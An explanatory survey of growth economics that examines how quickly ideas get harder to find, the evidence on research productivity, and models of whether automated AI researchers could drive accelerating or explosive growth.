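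This helps to explain Jones's result about shrinking populations. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year has only as many person-years ahead of it as a constant population lives in a century, so in the table it eventually reaches the 59 percent gain that the constant population reaches after 100 years. Stagnation in Jones's model means that the later, richer lives never take place, but it does not make the life at any given place in the sequence worse.

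Kuruc's exact result depends on λ being 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work, they produce more when they are spread over time. With λ = 3/4, half as many people working for twice as long produce 19 percent more research, so a smaller population gives each person access to better technology. With Kremer's estimate of 6/5, they produce 13 percent less, and the usual argument for a large population holds. Forgetting is another reason to prefer a large population, since more people can use an idea before it is lost. Kuruc calculates that this effect is probably too small to outweigh duplication, but economists have hardly studied how fast knowledge disappears.

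The argument also compares places in a sequence rather than particular people. Someone who is 30 today will live through roughly the same calendar years however many children others have. If fewer children are born, that person will see fewer discoveries in those years, even though people at each place in the sequence are no worse off. Kuruc's equation therefore leaves out a reason for people already alive to care about progress per year.

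For humanity as a whole, Kuruc thinks the important question is whether a larger population now means that more people will ever live. If an asteroid were due to end human life on a fixed date, a larger population would mean that more people lived before then, and the additional people would have better technology than those before them. But if the main danger came from some future invention, a larger population would reach that invention sooner, after the same number of people had lived.

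## How quickly ideas get harder to find

Kremer's account of the past and Jones's forecasts for a shrinking population both depend on the duplication exponent, λ, and the difficulty exponent, β. Kremer's rough calculation gave λ = 6/5 and β = 3/5, while Jones usually uses λ = 1 and β = 3. Doubling the level of technology makes further proportional progress about one and a half times as hard with Kremer's β and eight times as hard with Jones's.

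### Research productivity

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If λ is 1, the idea production function makes this ratio equal to δ / A^β, so

β = yearly percentage fall in research productivity ÷ yearly percentage growth of technology

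The clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From 1971 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35 percent growth a year, but by the end of the period it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that rate. But chip density grew so much in that time that the implied β is only about 0.2.

To count researchers, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the earnings of college graduates, so that a pay rise is not counted as extra research. They estimate a β of about 3.1 for the whole American economy. However, the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, the pay of an equally able researcher rose faster than their series shows, and the number of researchers grew more slowly. Their *Online Appendix* (2019) therefore repeats the calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point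 a year faster. Where the table gives two figures for a crop, the first counts only research on the plants themselves, and the second adds research on protecting them from pests and disease.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Agriculture, worldwide research | 1980–2010 | −4.5% | 2.7 |
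| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% | 6.4 or 3.8 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% or −3.4% | 5.5 or 2.9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −5.1% or −2.3% | 5.7 or 2.6 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% | 1.8 or −1.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | not calculated |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have a much lower β because β measures how much harder research gets with each doubling of technology, not with each year. A doubling of chip density reduces research productivity by about 13 percent, while a doubling of corn yields, using the narrower count of research, reduces it by a factor of more than 80. The economy-wide β combines fields that differ this much, so it could change as their shares of the economy change.

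The crops also show how much estimates of research productivity depend on which research one counts. For cotton, adding research on crop protection turns a decline in research productivity into a rise.

In medicine, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold after 1970, but the number of new drugs that regulators approved each year showed little trend. Approvals per researcher had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered somewhat, so that by 2014 the total decline was a factor of 5. These figures use the original wage series. Bloom and colleagues calculate no β here because they count drugs instead of percentage improvements, and they warn that a count doesn't measure how much each drug matters. They also mention that companies may increasingly be repeating one another's failures, which in the model would be a sign of a low λ rather than a high β.

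Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why proportional growth should be the benchmark for "harder". The question is fair for chips, where β is below 1 and each researcher therefore adds more transistors to a chip than earlier researchers did. It matters less for the whole economy, where β is around 3 and even the absolute gain per researcher shrinks.

### Steady growth reveals only a ratio

All these values of β assume that λ is 1. On a steady growth path, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so data on steady growth determine only that ratio. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.27. Both a λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8 fit these growth rates.

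After a sudden doubling of the number of researchers, technology at first grows twice as fast with the first pair, but only 41 percent faster with the second. The doubling eventually raises the level of technology by the same 21 percent with both pairs.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys four ways to estimate the exponents. The simplest is to divide one growth rate by the other, as above. Linear regression can in principle separate λ from β, but it requires technology to rise in every period, and measured American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the idea production function and finds the exponents that make the actual history most probable. Bayesian methods start from a plausible range for each exponent and narrow it with the data, which helps when there are few observations.

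Maximum likelihood estimation on Bloom and colleagues' American data gives a β of 5.42 and a λ of 1.33, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. The estimates are so imprecise because research and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data help separate the two exponents only about as much as three independent observations would. The ratio λ/β is estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is above zero.

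The data do not establish that λ is above zero. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 artificial samples and got a negative λ in six of them, and a standard test could not reject a λ of zero. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove American productivity growth must do so for other reasons. Research may still have contributed, because it is hard to tell from two smoothly rising series whether one causes the other. But the finding that ideas get harder to find also depends on assuming that extra researchers contributed to growth. If they contributed nothing, there would be no need to explain why growth did not speed up as their numbers rose.

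Erdil and colleagues also cite two reviews by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira of earlier estimates. In one, Neves and Sequeira find that new ideas become only slightly harder to produce as the stock of ideas grows, which suggests a β well below 3. In the other, they find that extra research effort has strongly diminishing returns, which suggests a λ well below 1. Low values of both exponents can give much the same ratio as high values of both.

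### What counts as progress and as research

Economists cannot observe total factor productivity directly. They calculate its growth as the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain, so errors in measuring output or inputs also affect the productivity figure. For China after 1978, Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate of productivity growth of 3.6 percent a year and another of about zero. American statistics are less disputed, but they may miss some improvements in the quality of goods. If true productivity growth was one percentage point higher than the official 1.41 percent, the estimate of β falls from 3.7 to 2.1, holding λ at 1.

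Such errors can hardly bring β down to zero. Research effort grew more than 25-fold between 1948 and 2014. With λ at 1 and β at zero, productivity growth that began at 1 percent a year would therefore have exceeded 25 percent by 2014, which statisticians could not have overlooked. Errors in price statistics also do not affect chip density or crop yields, which are physical quantities. Some errors would make the estimate of β too low. If part of measured productivity growth came from a better allocation of talent, as in Jones's accounts, ideas grew more slowly than productivity, and the true β is higher.

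Another objection is that much research, such as medical and military research, does not aim at productivity. If the share that does halved between 1948 and 2014, the relevant research effort grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than the total, and β would be 2.9 rather than 3.7. Bloom and colleagues show that other measures of research, such as the number of researchers in rich countries, give similar or larger declines in research productivity. This only partly answers the objection, because those measures also include medical and military research.

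The studies of single technologies answer the objection better, since they match research to its purpose. However, Bloom and colleagues could include only the fields where they found such a match. They left out lighting, for example, because they could not add up all the research behind the electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that helped lower its price. Alexey Guzey and his co-authors argued in 2021 that the results, especially for chips, change under other reasonable measures of research. Erdil and colleagues think the weak statistical link between research and productivity in the American data strengthens this criticism.

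In a 2024 paper, Ekerdt and Wu argue that as research expands it draws in people who are less suited to it, which lowers average output even if ideas are no harder to find. This decline would end once the share of people in research stopped rising. Others argue that researchers need equipment as much as colleagues, and that a shortage of it has held them back. In 2009 Benjamin Jones found some direct evidence that research has become harder. He found that inventors make their first invention later in life, and work in larger teams, as knowledge in their field accumulates.

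### Patents and growth

Bloom and colleagues infer what happened to ideas by comparing research with growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that this assumes a fixed, one-to-one link between new ideas and growth. The method also lets economists explain any slowdown by choosing a suitable β for each period or industry. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues instead use patents to measure ideas directly, and link them to Census Bureau records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Over this period, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

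Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, and so did breakthrough patents, which differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Earlier studies had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues also find one in simple patent counts for publicly traded companies. But those companies' share of patents has shrunk, and manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 percent. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1 percent more on research obtained about 0.26 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was 0.48 percent. These are correlations within firms over time and do not prove causation, but they make a λ of zero harder to believe.

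Firms whose patents increased faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth unrelated to a firm's own patents did decline, especially after 2002. If Fort and colleagues are right, the problem is in turning inventions into growth.

Whether this contradicts a positive β depends on what a patent represents. If each patent adds the same absolute amount to technology, and λ is 1, patents per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β). A rise in patents per researcher then rules out a β above 1, including Jones's value of 3, but is compatible with a β between 0 and 1. If each patent raises technology by the same percentage, the rise contradicts any positive β.

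Patents may not measure ideas consistently over time. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Patent offices can also change their standards. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had lost value, their link with growth should have weakened.

The cause of the decline after 2002 matters for forecasts. If it was regulation or weak competition, governments could reverse the decline. But Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. In that case, the economy would still need ever more researchers to sustain its growth, much as Jones expects, even though each produced as many patents as before.

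### Refugees in post-war Germany

Because research and productivity rise together so smoothly, a sudden change in population would be more informative. One came after the Second World War, when the victorious powers moved about 8 million ethnic Germans from eastern Europe to West Germany, raising its population by almost 20 percent. Michael Peters (2022) uses this episode in *Market Size and Spatial Growth* to test whether more people make an economy more productive.

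The refugees could not choose where to live. The American and British military governments sent them mainly to places with housing, usually in the countryside, because bombing had destroyed so many homes in the cities. In 1950 refugees made up 40 percent of the population in some counties and almost none of it in others. Peters compared more than 500 counties, taking account of their economic condition before the war. He reports in *The Long-Run Impact of Immigration on Local and Aggregate Productivity* (Microeconomic Insights) that counties that received more refugees stayed more populous, moved from farming into manufacturing and opened more new factories. Their incomes were no higher by 1950 but grew faster over the following decades.

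In a comment on the study, Ciccone and Nimczik (2024) found that its measure of income per head changed over time. Peters had divided output by population in the early years, by a commuting-adjusted German statistic from 1957 to 1974, and by the number of workers from 1980. When they divided by population throughout, the effect on growth was no longer statistically significant. Using workers instead, they found that a refugee share 10 percentage points higher went with 6 to 8 percent more output per worker in 1961. Peters (2024), in *Update regarding data source*, replied that he had meant to measure output per worker and that the commuting statistic is an excellent stand-in for it.

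Both sides therefore find higher output per worker in 1961 where more refugees had settled, but it is less certain that the refugees caused it. The relation is negative without adjustments for pre-war conditions, so the result depends on those adjustments being adequate. Peters also used distance from the refugees' former homes to isolate differences in settlement unrelated to a county's prospects, but Ciccone and Nimczik show that his positive estimate disappears if one of the adjustments is allowed to differ for Bavaria. The relation with output per worker was also much weaker by 1980 and no longer statistically significant.

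Another comparison uses the border between the American occupation zone, which admitted refugees, and the French zone, which restricted them. Abel Schumann found that most differences across the border soon faded, except the difference in population growth. Ciccone and Nimczik later reported lasting gains in productivity, wages and incomes, for which Schumann had no data.

Comparisons between counties cannot show how much West Germany gained as a whole, because a county may grow by attracting factories that would otherwise have opened elsewhere. Peters therefore fitted a growth model to his county results and estimates that the refugees raised income per head in West Germany by 10 to 15 percent after 25 years. By comparison, a 20 percent larger population eventually raises incomes by only about 6 percent in Jones's accounts, where γ is one third.

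Even a correct estimate for West Germany would not apply to the world. The refugees left other places emptier, so the world had no more potential inventors than before. Much of the gain in the counties came from new factories and from people leaving farm work, and a poor region can grow this way with technology that already exists. Peters adds that wartime destruction may have made it unusually easy for new firms to locate anywhere, and that manufacturing was expanding at the time.

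The study could also miss part of the effect that Jones's theory predicts. If a refugee in Bavaria invented something that factories everywhere could use, all counties would gain, and comparing them would show no difference. The study is good evidence that a larger local market can raise productivity, but it does not measure λ or β for the world's stock of ideas.

### Modern values in Kremer's formula

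In a Malthusian economy, population growth accelerates if Kremer's exponent λ − sβ is above zero, where s is land's share of output. One can rewrite the exponent as

λ − sβ = β × (λ/β − s)

When β is positive, growth therefore accelerates if λ/β is larger than land's share. This condition is useful because modern data determine the ratio much better than they determine either exponent. The last two columns below are new calculations from published estimates, and neither Kremer nor Bloom and colleagues reported them. The fourth row uses a λ of 0.75 and a β that keeps the ratio close to that of Bloom and colleagues.

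| Source of values | λ | β | λ/β | Exponent, land share 1/3 | Exponent, land share 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| Bloom and colleagues, main result | 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| Bloom and colleagues, faster wage growth | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Similar ratio with more duplication | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1.33 | 5.42 | 0.25 | −0.48 | 0.79 |

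Kremer's ratio is so much higher because he assumed the research workforce grew by only 1 percent a year. In the American data it grew by about 5 percent a year, so each percentage point of productivity growth required far more additional research than in his calculation.

The fourth row shows why land's share matters so much. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, Kremer's population figures rise about 106-fold. With a λ of 0.75, the larger population produces 33 times as many ideas from the same stock of knowledge. If land's share is one third, technology must rise 4.7-fold to feed that population, which makes further progress 42 times as hard, so population growth ends up about a fifth slower than it began. If land's share is one tenth, technology needs to rise only 1.6-fold, progress becomes three times as hard, and population growth ends up about 11 times as fast.

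Modern estimates therefore still allow Kremer's explanation, but they now support it only if the land share is low. With a share of one third, most of them imply steady or slowing population growth during the farming era, which is closer to Hanson's account. With a share of one tenth, they imply exponents of 0.5 to 0.8. The lower end is close to Roodman's estimate for population, and the old population figures cannot rule it out. Even Kremer thought one third was generous, and a share of one fifth would give the fourth row an exponent of 0.27.

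All of this assumes that the modern exponents also held in the distant past. They describe professional research over 60 to 85 years, when effort grew largely because a rising share of people did research. Early farmers presumably made most of their improvements during ordinary work, and nobody has measured how quickly those became harder to find. Even if the exponents were the same, better modern data alone could not show how much growth should have accelerated, because that also depends on land's share. With a β of 2.4, moving land's share from one third to one tenth changes the exponent by 0.56, about the difference between steady growth and the acceleration that Roodman found.

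## The view that AI researchers would act like a growing population

Kremer's loop between population and ideas ended when richer parents began to have fewer children. Tom Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, and argues that advanced AI could start a similar loop. A society can spend extra output on AI systems even if its members don't want more children, and if those systems can do research, they add new ideas as extra people once did.

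The number of AI researchers could grow because more hardware can run more copies of a system, and more efficient software can run more copies on the same hardware. Neither requires waiting for children to grow up. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), once AI systems can match top researchers at about today's running costs, the hardware that a single leading AI company already has could run the equivalent of millions of them. These companies now employ thousands of people. At the present pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years.

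Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough for progress to accelerate by itself, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Computing power times efficiency

Suppose that AI can do everything a human AI researcher does. Let C be the computing power available for research, and let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that a doubling of A halves the computing power needed to run one researcher. The research workforce is then

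L = C × A

and substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

or, after dividing by A,

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of A^λ, but also uses up some of the easier improvements, which slows research by a factor of A^β. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Economists usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the software return. Ord derives the same equation but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. He traces the idea to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, who wrote similar equations for AI that speeds up progress in computer chips.

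In the following examples, hardware is fixed, λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.75 (β = 1) | r = 1 (β = 0.75) | r = 1.5 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Ninth doubling | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Total time for 10 doublings | 25 years | 10 years | 5.2 years |
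| Total time for 20 doublings | 164 years | 20 years | 6.1 years |

With r at 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after 6.3 years. With r at 0.75, progress keeps slowing down but is still much faster than it would be without the loop. A human staff of constant size with the same β of 1 would need more than a thousand years for ten doublings. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the values of r some researchers estimate from past AI progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

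Hardware is not in fact fixed. If computing power grows at a steady rate c and r is below 1, efficiency settles at a steady growth rate too:

steady growth rate of A = c × r / (1 − r)

This is Jones's formula for a growing population, with hardware in place of births and the feedback added. Software improves as fast as hardware at r = 0.5, three times as fast at 0.75, and nine times as fast at 0.9. Davidson and three co-authors, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued, software efficiency would eventually double every seven months too, even at r = 0.5. So if r is below 1, progress can't accelerate on fixed hardware, but it can still be very fast for as long as companies can keep buying chips at that rate.

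The equation counts researchers and holds their ability constant. Efficiency gains only make them cheaper to run, so Ord calls the outcome an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and thinks the literature still lacks a model of an actual intelligence explosion. He treats the equation as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

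### How the loop differs from Kremer's

For the same λ and β, Kremer's loop is much stronger than the software loop. This comparison is a new calculation based on his equations and the one for software. In both cases, research labour is proportional to A^m, and growth accelerates if λm is larger than β. For software on fixed hardware, m is 1 because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers that can run. In a Malthusian economy, m is 1/s, where s is land's share of output, so m is larger than 1.

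When better technology lets a population grow, the additional people work the land and help feed still more people. Additional AI researchers on fixed hardware, however, don't make any chips. Software on fixed hardware is therefore equivalent to the extreme case in which additional farmers add nothing to the harvest. In that case, land's share of output would be 1, and doubling technology would only double the population.

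AI researchers become more like farmers once their work pays for or improves hardware. If computing power doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency does, then m is 2, and λ/β only has to exceed one half for growth to accelerate. The last column below uses λ = 1 and β = 2.

| Setting | Research labour when A doubles | Growth accelerates if λ/β exceeds | Growth rate when A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
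| Farming, land share 1/10 | × 1,024 | 0.1 | × 256 |
| Farming, land share 1/3 | × 8 | 0.33 | × 2 |
| Software, hardware grows in step | × 4 | 0.5 | unchanged |
| Software, fixed hardware | × 2 | 1 | × 0.5 |

To match a farming economy with a land share of one third, computing power would have to quadruple with every doubling of efficiency.

However, A and β measure different things in the two settings. Doubling A in the farming economy doubles the harvest from the same land and workers, while in AI research it halves the computing power needed for a given performance. American productivity takes about 50 years to double at its postwar rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year, so efficiency doubles roughly every eight months. The β of about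 3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy therefore doesn't imply that r for software is one third. Even among the fields they studied, β varied enormously.

The size of β also depends on the unit. If engineers counted each fourfold gain in efficiency as one doubling, β would be twice as large, but so would m, because each such doubling would allow four times as many AI researchers to run. The ratio λm/β would stay the same, so it can be compared across settings, unlike β alone. The farming loop's advantage in the table is therefore real only if each doubling of A makes research harder by a similar factor in both settings, and the speed of past software progress suggests that the factors are not similar.

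### Automating research task by task

The equation L = C × A assumes that AI does all the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with partial automation instead. They see AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, and point out that machines had already taken over parts of research, such as searching libraries, sequencing genomes and solving equations. In their model, finding new ideas requires many tasks, and people do the ones that machines can't.

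If research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a lot of data analysis can't make up for a lack of experiments. In that case, if β is above zero, a one-time automation of a few more tasks speeds up research for a while, but long-run growth then returns to its old rate. The people doing the remaining tasks are still the scarce input, so their number still determines how fast research proceeds.

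The result changes if automation continues. Let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The same number of people can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research per person grows exponentially at some rate q. With λ at 1, the steady growth rate of technology becomes

(q + n) / β

where n is the growth rate of the number of human researchers. Automation thus enters Jones's formula exactly where population growth does. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, q is 2 percent. With β = 3, a research staff that never grows could then sustain technological growth of two thirds of a percent a year. Population growth of 1 percent gives only half as much.

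Aghion and colleagues then describe ways growth could accelerate without limit. One is to automate every task in making goods. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, so any further technological progress raises the economy's growth rate. If technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model, the growth rate rises exponentially but is finite at every date.

Automating every task in research has a stronger effect. Machines produce ideas, ideas raise output, and part of the output goes into building more machines. In the version Aghion and colleagues solve, technology becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below 1. When λ is 1, this is the same threshold as r = 1, although their loop runs through savings and machines rather than through more efficient code, as the software loop does. If β is 3, fully automating research would not be enough to make technology infinite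 at a finite date in their model.

A third route needs only partial automation in both goods and research, but it requires tasks that substitute for one another more easily. Let α be the automated share of tasks in making goods and b the automated share in research. Growth is then explosive if

σ / (1 − α) × b / β > 1

where σ measures how much ideas matter to production. The two factors follow the loop around. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output, and the extra output pays for machines that raise output again, until the stock of machines is σ/(1 − α) percent larger. Each additional percent of machines eventually raises technology by b/β percent. If the product exceeds 1, every trip around the loop yields more than the one before. With σ = 1 and equal shares in goods and research, the condition is met once machines do more than a third of all tasks if β is one half, but only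 above three quarters if β is 3.

In the last route, if AI improves its own cognitive ability with increasing returns, that ability explodes first, and the rest of the economy follows to the extent that better thinking can speed up physical work. Aghion and colleagues doubt that better thinking could do so directly, because production needs physical tasks, but a superintelligent system might find much faster ways to improve those tasks.

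They also raise several objections. Some essential tasks may resist automation or improvement. Computers became about 10^11 times as fast after the Second World War, yet economic growth did not accelerate. If new inventions displace old ones too quickly, firms may also lose the incentive to pay for the human part of research. The objection most relevant to β is about why ideas get harder to find. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and an AI system that could absorb far more knowledge than a person might avoid that problem. But if ideas get harder to find because people found the easy ones first, AI would face the same shortage. As the three economists put it, AI may help the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond." Automation might therefore remove part of the β measured for human research, but nobody has measured how much.

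### A network of feedback loops

Aghion and colleagues model technology as a single stock. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, divides it among sectors, and progress in one sector can speed progress in others. In the technological loop, better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and better chips make it possible to run more of them. These researchers can work on software, chips or technology in the rest of the economy. In the economic loop, automation and new technology raise output, and the extra output pays for more computing power and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

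Whether they are depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each. Davidson and colleagues took the figures on research mainly from Bloom and colleagues and a study of progress in language models. They found that if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, including research, the threshold is only 13 percent. At 8 percent, the economy's steady growth rate would already have doubled. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods.

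A simplified example, which leaves out the economic loop and isn't calibrated as their model is, shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose that AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times chip quality, and that AI does a share f of the tasks in both software and chip research. A 1 percent rise in AI labour then raises research effort by f percent. Let r be the software return and h the corresponding ratio for chips. The extra effort eventually improves software by f × r percent and chips by f × h percent, so AI labour grows by a further f × (r + h) percent. The loop accelerates if this further growth is more than the initial 1 percent.

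If λ is 1, the β of 0.2 for chip density makes h equal to 5. If r is also 1, the threshold for f is one sixth, or about 17 percent, which is close to the 13 percent in the full model. This result comes almost entirely from the exceptionally low β for chips rather than from software. If h were 1, AI would have to do half of all research tasks. The 13 percent threshold therefore depends a good deal on whether chip designers can keep finding improvements as easily as they did between 1971 and 2014.

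In this example, a small amount of automation elsewhere can also matter once AI does all software research. With r at 0.8, software alone falls short of the threshold. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research, that adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05, just over the threshold.

In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors, Davidson and colleagues find that output reaches infinity within six years. Korinek, one of the four, gave a shorter figure, "as little as three years", when he described the result to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Korinek did the research at the University of Virginia and has since joined Anthropic, which is trying to automate its own research.

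Both the threshold and the six years assume that abundant automated work can make up for slow progress on the tasks that people still do. Davidson and colleagues consider these weak links important, and say they would make AI-driven growth trail off unless AI took over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to show dramatic growth. In the model, growth changes from steady to accelerating at 13 percent, but an economy at 14 percent would at first look much like one at 12, so the threshold is of little use for predicting when dramatic growth would begin.

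### Three centuries of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI researchers could also transform technology without any feedback loop, simply by becoming numerous. They consider the decade after AI begins to contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs larger, and AI research does not speed up AI progress. Each year, the computing power for running AI systems still doubles, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient.

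Together these trends multiply AI research effort by five each year, or by about ten million over the decade. At the rates of progress in early 2025, effort would instead have grown 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year and takes almost 18 years to double.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the fivefold yearly growth into the idea production function for the whole economy, with the λ of 0.75 and the β of 2.4 that Bloom and colleagues also use. If research effort grows 4 percent a year, productivity grows 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year, which serves as the normal pace. If research effort grows fivefold each year, they calculate that productivity would rise about 50-fold in ten years, equal to more than three hundred years of progress at the normal pace.

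When research effort grows by a constant factor, the equation has an exact solution, which gives a somewhat smaller rise of 33-fold, or about 280 years of progress. Solving the equation in one-year steps, with each year's progress based on research effort at the end of that year, gives a factor of about 49, which is probably where their figure comes from. The table uses the exact solution to show what happens if effort grows more slowly.

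| Growth in research effort | Total increase over ten years | Productivity after ten years | Years of progress at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | × 1.5 | × 1.13 | 10 |
| Fivefold over the whole decade | × 5 | × 1.21 | 15 |
| 50% a year | × 58 | × 1.6 | 36 |
| Doubling every year | × 1,024 | × 2.8 | 81 |
| Tripling every year | × 59,000 | × 7.8 | 164 |
| Fivefold every year | × 9.8 million | × 33 | 279 |

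The projection of 280 years of progress in a decade depends on research effort growing fivefold every year. If effort grew fivefold over the whole decade, the result would be 15 years of progress. But the yearly rate could be well below fivefold and still produce a century of progress in a decade. That requires effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, slightly more than the one doubling a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. Growth of half as many orders of magnitude as in their conservative scenario would be just enough.

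One such error may be the assumption that when training becomes 2.5 times as efficient, a company can run 2.5 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. The falling price of running models supports this assumption, but the theoretical argument cited for it implies that the compute needed to run a model falls only by the square root of the gain in training efficiency. Research effort would then grow about 3.2-fold a year, and the decade would produce roughly 175 years of progress.

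The split between λ and β matters less here than it does for software on fixed hardware. This projection takes the growth in research effort as given, so it doesn't require r to be above 1, and the result depends mostly on the ratio λ/β, which the American data determine fairly well. With the same ratio, ten years of fivefold growth produce about 310 years of progress if λ is 1, and still produce about 220 if λ is 0.5.

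The form of the equation is a greater source of doubt. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in simultaneous research effort multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor, about 5.6 when λ is 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort. This might happen if researchers first divided up the work they could do in parallel and then had to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence.

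In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises yearly growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent. Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade and averages about 10.6 percent over the ten years, equivalent to 70 years of progress at the present pace. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Including it, with a β of 2.4, cuts the total to about 35 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is no longer clear under these assumptions. They expect AI systems to get around many of the delays by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations and choosing the rest more carefully. The American record isn't enough to determine which equation is right, because it covers only about a 25-fold increase in research effort. Over that range, a logarithm with a low β and a power law with a higher β can fit much the same growth, but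 they give very different results at ten million times today's effort.

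## The view that bottlenecks would separate AI researchers from added people

A newly hired person can take up any research task, such as reading the literature, building equipment, monitoring an experiment or persuading a hospital to join a trial, whereas an AI system adds labour only on the tasks it can do. If research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks that still need people become weak links that limit progress, however many AI researchers there are.

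Suppose that research consists of two such kinds of work, each done by half the staff (with an elasticity of 0.3, explained below). Doubling the staff doubles research effort. If instead AI does an unlimited amount of the first kind and everybody moves to the second, research effort rises 2.7-fold. Running a million more AI systems would not raise it further. With λ = 1 and β = 3, this one-time rise eventually makes technology 39 percent better than it would otherwise be. A research staff that grows by 1 percent a year would reach the same effort after about a century, and its effort would keep growing.

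In Aghion and colleagues' model, automation can substitute for population growth only because machines keep taking over more tasks. The dispute is therefore about how much the remaining tasks matter and how quickly machines can learn them.

### The weak-link formula

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the most detailed version of the argument. It is a draft from March 2026, and they warn that its numbers may change. Leaving out weights, their equation for output Y is

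Y^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum, over all tasks, of (output of the task)^((σ−1)/σ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the exponent −7/3. A task's term in the sum therefore shrinks as its output rises, and approaches zero as that output grows without limit.

Under competition, a task that accounts for a share x of total costs also accounts for a share x of the sum. If its output becomes unlimited and nothing else changes, the sum falls to 1 − x of its old value, and total output rises by a factor of

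(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, the factor is 1/(1 − x), the same as for a job whose steps are done one after another. If a machine instantly does a step that used to take 2 percent of the time, the job takes 98 percent as long, and people can do about 2 percent more jobs.

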